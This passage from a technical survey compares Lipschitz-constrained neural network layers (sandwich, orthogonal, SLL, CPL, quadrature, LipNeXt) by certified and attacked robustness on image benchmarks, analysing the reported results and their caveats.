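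ReLU puts the orthogonal network at a disadvantage, because orthogonal layers work much better with MaxMin, as Anil and colleagues found. The 2C2F results are good evidence that coupling the layers helps a ReLU network, but they don't show that coupling beats the best layer-wise design.

Sandwich layers and LipKernel rely on the same matrix inequalities, yet they differ by 0.7 points at a bound of 1. LipKernel keeps a 4×4 kernel, while a sandwich convolution can spread its kernel over the whole image, which makes it much slower to evaluate. Kernel size can't fully explain the difference, because the orthogonal convolutions also spread over the image and do worst.

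### Attacks and certificates

The unconstrained network has zero certified accuracy even at the smallest radius, but it looks fairly robust when Pauli and colleagues attack it with projected gradient descent. This attack repeatedly changes the image in the direction that raises the loss, while keeping the total change within a given length.

| Network | Accuracy under attack, length 1 | Length 2 | Length 3 |
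|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 69.5% | 61.9% | 59.6% |
| Orthogonal, bound 1 | 83.7% | 65.2% | 60.4% |
| Sandwich, bound 1 | 90.5% | 76.5% | 72.0% |
| LipKernel, bound 1 | 88.3% | 72.2% | 67.8% |
| LipKernel, bound 4 | 88.6% | 49.6% | 39.7% |

At length 3, the unconstrained network appears 20 points more robust than LipKernel with a bound of 4.

The search found a slope of 221.7 somewhere in the unconstrained network, so its Lipschitz constant is at least that large. To certify an image at radius 36/255, the gap between the top two scores would have to exceed $\sqrt2\cdot221.7\cdot0.141\approx44$. At that gap, the network gives the second class a probability of about $10^{-19}$, so pushing the scores that far apart reduces the training loss by almost nothing. Even the exact constant would therefore certify few images, if any. But the steep region may lie far from any digit, so a certified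 accuracy of zero doesn't show that small changes to real digits can fool the network.

Accuracy under attack, by contrast, can only overstate robustness, because it counts the images for which one particular search found no harmful change. The search may miss a harmful change because the loss is nearly flat around the image. When the correct class leads by a wide margin, the gradient of the cross-entropy can be so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. A low Lipschitz bound keeps the scores closer together, which makes the gradient less likely to vanish in this way.

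The attack may not be making full use of the longer changes it is allowed. A long enough change can turn any digit into any other, so accuracy should keep falling as the permitted length grows. But the unconstrained network's accuracy falls by only 2.3 points between lengths 2 and 3, and the decline also slows for the networks with a bound of 1.

The true robust accuracy lies between the certified figure and the figure under attack. For the unconstrained network at length 1, it could be anywhere from 0% to 69.5%. For the sandwich network with a bound of 2 at length 0.42, it is between 95.4% and 98.9%; the upper limit is the network's ordinary accuracy, which robust accuracy can't exceed.

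### Sandwich layers on a curve and on photographs

In 2023, Wang and Manchester compared sandwich layers with three alternatives. Their simplest task was to fit a square wave, which jumps between 0 and 1 at three points. No network with a Lipschitz bound can reproduce a jump, so the best fit crosses each one at the steepest slope the bound permits. The table shows the steepest slope they found as a share of the permitted slope.

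| Bound | AOL | Orthogonal | SLL | Sandwich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.2% | 74.1% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 45.2% | 72.8% | 90.5% | 99.3% |
| 10 | 47.9% | 64.5% | 67.9% | 94.0% |

At a bound of 1, each layer of the AOL, orthogonal and sandwich networks came within 1% of its own limit. The slack in the AOL and orthogonal networks therefore came from how their layers combine. One likely reason is that the square wave needs three steep pieces, but Neumayer and colleagues proved that a ReLU network with layer norms of at most 1 can have full slope on only one linear piece.

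For image classification, Wang and Manchester used the same convolutional architecture, in several sizes, for AOL, orthogonal and sandwich layers. SLL needs residual blocks, so they tested it in its own, much larger architecture. They tried Lipschitz bounds from 0.5 to 16 and kept the one with the best accuracy under attacks of length 36/255. On CIFAR-100, that bound was 2. They generated the attacks with AutoAttack, a standard combination of several methods, and averaged each figure over three runs.

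| CIFAR-100 network | Parameters | Test accuracy | Under attack, 36/255 | Seconds per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL, small | 3 million | 30.4% | 25.1% | 18 |
| Orthogonal, small | 3 million | 48.7% | 38.6% | 20 |
| Sandwich, small | 3 million | 54.2% | 44.3% | 19 |
| SLL, small | 41 million | 52.9% | 41.9% | 29 |
| Orthogonal, large | 48 million | 52.2% | 42.5% | 55 |
| Sandwich, large | 48 million | 57.5% | 48.5% | 78 |
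| SLL, large | 118 million | 54.8% | 44.0% | 121 |

The two small networks with orthogonal and sandwich layers are the fairest to compare, because they match in bound, size and training time. The sandwich network is 5.5 points more accurate, and it also beats the orthogonal network that has 16 times as many parameters. On Tiny-ImageNet, the small sandwich network reached 34.7% and the small orthogonal one 29.7%. On CIFAR-10, however, SLL with 41 million parameters was slightly better than the sandwich network with 3 million.

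With a suitable bound, all the methods except AOL also classified unperturbed CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images more accurately than an unconstrained convolutional network. The sandwich networks needed less than half as many passes through the data to get below that network's final test error. This advantage disappeared when the bound was too low.

For certified accuracy, Wang and Manchester compared their networks only with published SLL results.

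| Data | Network | Parameters | Test accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | SLL, small | 41 million | 44.9% | 34.7% | 26.8% | 20.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | SLL, extra large | 236 million | 46.5% | 36.5% | 28.4% | 22.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Sandwich | 26 million | 46.3% | 35.3% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | SLL, small | 167 million | 26.6% | 19.5% | 12.2% | 10.4% |
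| Tiny-ImageNet | SLL, extra large | 1.1 billion | 32.1% | 23.0% | 16.9% | 12.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Sandwich | 39 million | 33.4% | 24.7% | 18.1% | 13.4% |

On Tiny-ImageNet, the sandwich network outperforms an SLL network 28 times its size. On CIFAR-100, the much larger SLL network does better than the sandwich network at every radius, and even the small SLL network does better at the two larger radii.

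These certified networks use last-layer normalisation, which rescales every row of the final weight matrix to length 1. Wang and Manchester acknowledge that the complete model may then exceed its prescribed bound. For instance, ten identical rows of length 1 form a matrix of norm $\sqrt{10}\approx3.2$. Certificates can still be valid if they use the actual distance between the rows of two classes. That distance can be as large as 2, so combining the prescribed bound with the usual factor of $\sqrt2$ would not always give a valid certificate.

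### Seven kinds of layer with a day of training each

In their 2024 comparison, Prach and colleagues trained each network for 24 hours on one A100 graphics processor, so slower methods made fewer passes through the data. They tested seven kinds of layer at up to four sizes, from about 1.5 million to 100 million parameters. They tuned the learning rate and weight decay with 16 short runs per setting, or 12 on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten easily distinguished classes. All the networks have a bound of 1 and use MaxMin activations, which removes the handicap that ReLU imposes on orthogonal layers. The table shows certified accuracy at 36/255 for the best size of each kind of layer.

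| Layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skew orthogonal convolution (SOC) | 66.3% | 34.9% | 21.2% | 78.4% |
| Convex potential layer (CPL) | 65.2% | 33.2% | 20.3% | 82.4% |
| Layer-wise orthogonal training (LOT) | 64.6% | 32.5% | 21.9% | – |
| SDP-based Lipschitz layer (SLL) | 62.8% | 30.5% | 18.8% | 78.0% |
| AOL | 61.5% | 31.4% | 21.0% | 79.9% |
| Block orthogonal convolution (BCOP) | 61.5% | 31.2% | 17.2% | 80.1% |
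| Orthogonal layers from the Cayley transform | 61.1% | 30.5% | 19.5% | 75.8% |

SLL, the layer derived explicitly from a semidefinite condition, ranks fourth on CIFAR-10 and near the bottom on the other three datasets. CPL does better on all four, although SLL was designed to correct CPL's weakness when one direction in the weights dominates. CPL also satisfies a semidefinite condition, since its proof relies on the activation's slope being between 0 and 1. So the ranking doesn't separate layers based on matrix inequalities from orthogonal ones. Prach and colleagues think a direct path through the layer matters more. Layers that add something to their input (CPL, SLL and SOC) generally did better, followed by layers that start training as the identity, such as AOL and LOT.

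Speed doesn't explain the ranking either. The *Technical Appendix of “1-Lipschitz Layers Compared”* lists how many training passes each method completes in two hours. On CIFAR, the second-smallest SLL network completes 703, while the LOT network of the same size completes only 68. Yet after 24 hours of training on CIFAR-10, LOT certified 64.6% of the images and SLL 62.0%. Memory limited LOT more than speed did, because its largest version didn't fit into 80 gigabytes. For most methods, the second-largest network beat the largest, which completed too few passes in 24 hours.

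The comparison includes no method that shares gain matrices between layers, since SLL bounds each block separately. Prach and colleagues left out sandwich layers because the gradient nearly vanished during training. In a small test network, the gradient norm was 0.18 at the last layer and 0.0000003 at the first convolution. Each group of five convolutions reduced it by a factor of 10 to 15. Wang and Manchester's sandwich networks trained quickly, so the cause may be this architecture's depth or initialisation. It is still a practical drawback, because constraining the whole network is of little use if the early layers don't learn.

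The ranking also applies to a single radius, for which Prach and colleagues tuned the training. The technical appendix lists earlier published results for a CPL network and an SLL network with 236 million parameters each. At a radius of 36/255, the CPL network certified 64.4% of CIFAR-10 images and the SLL network certified 65.8%. At 108/255, the figures were 33.0% and 51.3%. The CPL network was more accurate on unperturbed images (78.5% against 73.3%), so part of the difference may come from how each group traded ordinary accuracy for robustness.

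Training conditions can matter nearly as much as the type of layer. On CIFAR-100, SLL certified at most 30.5% of images within the 24-hour budget, but 34.7% in the smallest published version that Wang and Manchester cite. This 4.2-point difference is close to the 4.4-point difference between the best and worst of the seven layers.

### Training losses at ten bounds

Kuang and colleagues compared how well different methods minimise the training loss at the same Lipschitz bound. They trained MNIST classifiers with hidden layers of width 100 for 200 passes through the data at each of ten bounds between 10 and 100. Their quadrature networks use cosine and sine together as one activation, and an adjustable penalty keeps the product bound near its target. They also trained ordinary ReLU networks with the same penalty to see how much the activation contributes. The table gives the training cross-entropy,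 in millionths, at five of the bounds.

| Bound | Sandwich | CPL | SLL | AOL | ReLU with penalty | Quadrature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 440 | 305 | 395 | 16,600 | 3,300 | 548 |
| 16.7 | 41.7 | 31.6 | 48.0 | 4,600 | 322 | 36.6 |
| 21.5 | 9.85 | 12.5 | 26.4 | 2,100 | 83.9 | 8.97 |
| 59.9 | 0.194 | 1.33 | 7.04 | 24.5 | 0.181 | 0.0321 |
| 100 | 0.0209 | 0.293 | 2.35 | 5.51 | 0.0152 | 0.0084 |

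CPL has the lowest loss at the three tightest bounds, and the quadrature network has the lowest at the other seven. At a bound of 100, the quadrature network's loss is 2.5 times lower than the sandwich network's.

These are training losses, and they are all tiny. When one rival class is much closer than the rest, the cross-entropy is about $e^{-g}$, where $g$ is the gap between the top two scores. Losses of 0.0084 and 0.0209 millionths therefore correspond to gaps of about 18.6 and 17.7, so the quadrature network's certified radius would be only about 5% larger. Test accuracy hardly varied, ranging from 98.05% to 98.79% over all methods and bounds. Kuang and colleagues didn't compare certified accuracy on test images, so it is unclear whether the differences in loss would carry over to it.

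In their ReLU experiments, the sandwich networks and the penalised ReLU networks have the same layer widths, but the sandwich parameterisation covers a larger set of functions, including every ReLU network that meets the product bound. With perfect training, the sandwich network could therefore never have the higher loss. Its loss is 7.5 times lower at a bound of 10, but the penalised ReLU network does slightly better at the three loosest bounds. The larger set of functions helps when the bound is tight, but ease of training seems to matter more when the bound is loose.

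The losses aren't all measured in quite the same way. Each is a running average over roughly the last thousand small batches, but for the two methods with a penalty, the average includes only the steps at which the network met its bound. Kuang and colleagues also left out MaxMin, the strongest layer-wise activation, because networks using it took too long to run.

### Compressing digits

Kuang and colleagues also trained autoencoders under a Lipschitz bound of 1 to compress MNIST images to $d$ numbers and reconstruct them. They compared the networks with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the $d$ directions along which the training images vary most. PCA is the best method that uses only a linear map and a shift. The table gives the mean squared error per pixel on test images, in thousandths, from one run per network.

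| Method | $d=8$ | $d=16$ | $d=32$ | $d=64$ | $d=128$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 37.44 | 26.86 | 16.83 | 9.05 | 4.23 |
| Sandwich | 41.65 | 30.12 | 18.65 | 11.71 | 7.58 |
| CPL | 37.44 | 26.86 | 16.84 | 9.06 | 4.21 |
| Orthogonalised weights with MaxMin | 37.44 | 26.86 | 16.83 | 9.05 | 4.21 |
| ReLU with penalty | 37.44 | 27.88 | 18.63 | 10.34 | 5.89 |
| Quadrature | 33.05 | 22.23 | 12.99 | 6.90 | 3.36 |

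The quadrature network's error is 12% to 24% lower than PCA's on both test and training images. CPL and MaxMin match PCA almost exactly, which suggests that they learned little beyond a linear projection.

The sandwich network does worse than PCA at every width, with 11% to 81% higher error on the training images. A sandwich network can reproduce PCA within its constraint, because the projection onto $d$ directions and the map back both have norm 1, and large enough biases keep every ReLU active for all images with pixel values between 0 and 1. Training therefore failed to find a better network that the constraint allowed. Each network was trained only once, so it's unclear whether another initialisation or learning rate would have helped.

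The bound of 1 also means something different for each network, because Kuang and colleagues let each one learn its own way of measuring length, through a matrix $U$ trained along with the weights. The bound in ordinary Euclidean length is the original bound times the condition number of $U$, which they didn't limit. If the condition number is 10, the Euclidean bound is 10, while PCA has a Euclidean constant of exactly 1. The other networks had the same freedom and didn't beat PCA by much, so the learned norm alone doesn't explain the quadrature network's lead. But the quadrature network might not lead if the Euclidean bounds were equal.

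### The highest certified accuracies

The systems with the highest certified accuracy constrain each layer or penalise the product bound. The technical appendix by Prach and colleagues traces the CIFAR-10 record up to 2024. The following selection is in order of publication.

| System | Constraint | Parameters | Generated training images | Test accuracy | Certified, 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
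| BCOP | Orthogonal layers | 2 million | No | 72.1% | 58.2% |
| SOC | Orthogonal layers | 24 million | No | 76.4% | 61.9% |
| LOT | Orthogonal layers | 27 million | No | 76.8% | 64.4% |
| SLL | Bound on each residual block | 236 million | No | 73.3% | 65.8% |
| LOT with added data | Orthogonal layers | 5 million | Yes | 81.4% | 69.1% |
| GloRo LiResNet | Product bound in the loss | 49 million | Yes | 82.1% | 70.1% |
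| Cholesky LiResNet | Orthogonal layers | 49 million | Yes | 87.0% | 78.1% |

The last three systems trained on additional images from diffusion models, which generate new pictures resembling the training set. LOT gained 4.7 points with the added data, even though its network had less than a fifth as many parameters as before. That gain is close to the 5.2-point gap between the best and worst layers in the 24-hour comparison on CIFAR-10. The increase from 70.1% to 78.1% came with both a new way of making layers orthogonal and images from a different diffusion model, and the table doesn't separate their effects. Comparing a system trained on generated images with one trained without them is a poor way to judge their Lipschitz constraints.

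In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) report higher ordinary and certified accuracy than earlier Lipschitz-based methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. They also trained networks with one to two billion parameters on ImageNet, the large photograph collection from which Tiny-ImageNet comes. There they report an improvement of up to 8% over other Lipschitz methods in certified accuracy at radius 1, which is about seven times the radius of 36/255. Randomised smoothing, a rival technique that averages a classifier's answers over many noisy copies of an image, can also reach high certified accuracy, but its guarantees hold only with a stated probability. Prach and colleagues say it can require up to 100,000 evaluations per image.

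LipNeXt uses orthogonal weight matrices and keeps the product bound at 1. Its activation, β-Abs, builds on the absolute value, whose slope is always 1 or −1. The semidefinite inequalities would help little here, because they give no better bound than the rescaled product when an activation's slopes may lie anywhere between −1 and 1.

Most of the novelty in LipNeXt lies in making orthogonal layers fast enough for large networks. Earlier methods computed an orthogonal matrix from free parameters at every step. Hu and colleagues update the orthogonal matrix $X$ directly, replacing it with

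$$X\exp(A),\qquad A^\top=-A .$$

The exponential of such a matrix $A$ is always orthogonal, so the product is too. Large networks train with small steps, which makes $A$ small, and the first few terms of the exponential series are then enough. When the square root of the sum of $A$'s squared entries is below 0.05, they use only

$$I+A+\tfrac12A^2 .$$

The shortened series gives a matrix that isn't exactly orthogonal. For a rotation in a plane by a small angle $\theta$, it stretches vectors by a factor of about $1+\theta^4/8$, which at the limit of 0.05 is two parts in ten million. Over a thousand such steps, this could add up to 0.02%. Hu and colleagues therefore replace every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of each pass through the data. They estimate the extra work at no more than five matrix multiplications per update.

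LipNeXt also has no ordinary convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel with circular padding preserves the length of every image only if its kernel has one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution shifts the image and may flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one pixel in each direction and uses the orthogonal matrices for mixing. This avoids both the Fourier transforms of sandwich convolutions and the repeated convolutions of SOC.

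According to Hu and colleagues, most earlier certified systems had at most 32 million parameters and soon stopped improving as they grew, while LipNeXt keeps improving into the billions. Size alone doesn't produce such gains. An SLL network with 1.1 billion parameters certified fewer Tiny-ImageNet images than a sandwich network with 39 million. LipNeXt differs from earlier systems in architecture, optimiser and size, so its results can't be credited to orthogonality alone. The largest sandwich network in Wang and Manchester's experiments has 48 million parameters, and the advantage of coupled layers remains untested at twenty or more times that size.
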